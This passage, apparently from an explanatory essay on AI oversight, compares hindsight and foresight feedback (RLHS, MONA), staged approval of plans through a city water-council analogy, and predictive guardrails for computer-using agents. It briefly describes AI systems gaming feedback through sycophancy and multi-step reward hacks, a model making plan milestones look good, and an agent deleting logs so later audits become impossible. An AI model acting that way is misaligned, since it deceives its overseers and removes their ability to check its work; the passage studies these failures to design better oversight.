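Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback for this reason. They say RLHS addresses sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which takes only one step, but outcome feedback can reward multi-step hacks. For future superhuman systems, they expect foresight to be safer, with other methods used against single-step hacks.

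The two sets of results are compatible. In the shopping task, the outcome was a fair measure of the customer's interests, and the problem lay in the evaluators' predictions. In the loan task, the outcome itself rewarded discrimination. A council has more reason to use hindsight if its records of dry taps are trustworthy but its engineers are easily impressed, and more reason to use foresight if the records come from meters that the model chose.

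Evaluators who judge advice in hindsight can also mark down good advice because of bad luck. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that feedback based only on outcomes does not show whether the agent could have anticipated them. One simulated drought might make a sound repair plan look foolish, so evaluators should see many simulated futures.

### Approving only the next stage

The council can also limit the damage from a bad forecast without training a model, by committing only to the next reversible step and deciding in advance which results will stop the plan.

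In an earlier example, full funding for plan A had a 0.7 chance of lasting to year three. Plan A succeeded with probability 0.8 if it did and 0.3 if it didn't, or 0.65 overall. Suppose that plan B would succeed with probability 0.55 if the council chose it today and 0.50 if the council switched to it in year three. If the council starts plan A but switches when the funding fails, its chance of success is

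0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

If an interruption costs 400 million, the option to switch is worth 0.06 × 400 = 24 million. The council should pay for a break clause in the contract if the clause costs less than that.

Staging helps even more if the funding forecast was too high. If the funding's true chance of lasting is 0.4, fully committing to plan A succeeds with probability 0.50, worse than choosing plan B today, while the staged version still succeeds with probability 0.62. But if the funding forecast was right and the 0.8 should have been 0.5, the funding milestone would not reveal the error. The staged plan would then have a 0.50 chance of success, and plan B would have been the better choice.

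The council should set the stopping rule before work starts, because councillors who have spent three years defending a project may find reasons to excuse a missed milestone. A strict rule will also stop some good plans. The table shows how often three kinds of network would get through six independent milestones.

| Network | Chance of meeting each milestone | Survives if the first miss stops the plan | Survives if the second miss stops it |
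|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.95 | 74% | 97% |
| Serious early faults | 0.60 | 5% | 23% |
| Joints that fail after eight years | 0.90 | 53% | 89% |

Allowing one miss lets through most of the sound networks that the strict rule would stop, but also nearly nine in ten of the networks with bad joints.

Staging also fails when a step cannot be undone. Once the city has demolished its old pumping stations, it can no longer go back to plan B. Several steps that each seem reversible can have the same effect, as when repair crews leave and the old mains decay during the rebuild. If by year six plan A's chance of success has fallen to 0.35 and plan B's to 0.30, the council should continue with plan A, disappointing as it is. To avoid that position, it should schedule the most informative work first and the demolition last, and ask the model before each stage which alternatives that stage would rule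 out.

Developers should not reward a model for meeting milestones in a plan it is running. Such rewards would give it a reason to make the milestones look good, which is the kind of incentive MONA removes.

Researchers are testing a much faster form of staged approval for AI agents that use computers. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that predicts the short- and long-term risks of each proposed action and can block the action or make the agent replan. In one of its examples, an agent cleans up log files, which seems reasonable but makes later audits impossible. A city would do something similar if it threw away its old meter records before checking the new meters.

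The results so far are mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could consult predictions, and agents whose actions were restricted by them. It found the predictions unreliable for safety-critical risks, especially over longer horizons. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that using a language model to look ahead before every action can take a lot of computation, and instead uses a small network to keep a running estimate of risk. A council with six stages to approve needs fewer forecasts, so it can make each one much more thorough.

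### Which errors each method tolerates

MONA can work despite random errors in the overseer's approval, and the overseer does not need to know which hacks are possible. But MONA does not correct the overseer's consistent mistakes. If the engineers overrate a new type of pipe joint, MONA trains the model to choose it.

Hindsight simulation works even when evaluators are easily misled. It also works when the simulator makes the same error about the two plans being compared, since overestimating each by 0.1 leaves their order unchanged. An error about only one plan can reverse the order.

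Approving the plan in stages can work despite large forecasting errors about anything that becomes visible while the council can still switch, such as the funding. But if the joints will fail in year eight and nobody suspects it, the engineers will approve them, the simulation will leave out the failure, and the network will probably meet its milestones. Before giving up its old pipes, the council would need separate evidence, such as a laboratory test that puts the joints through years of wear in a few months.
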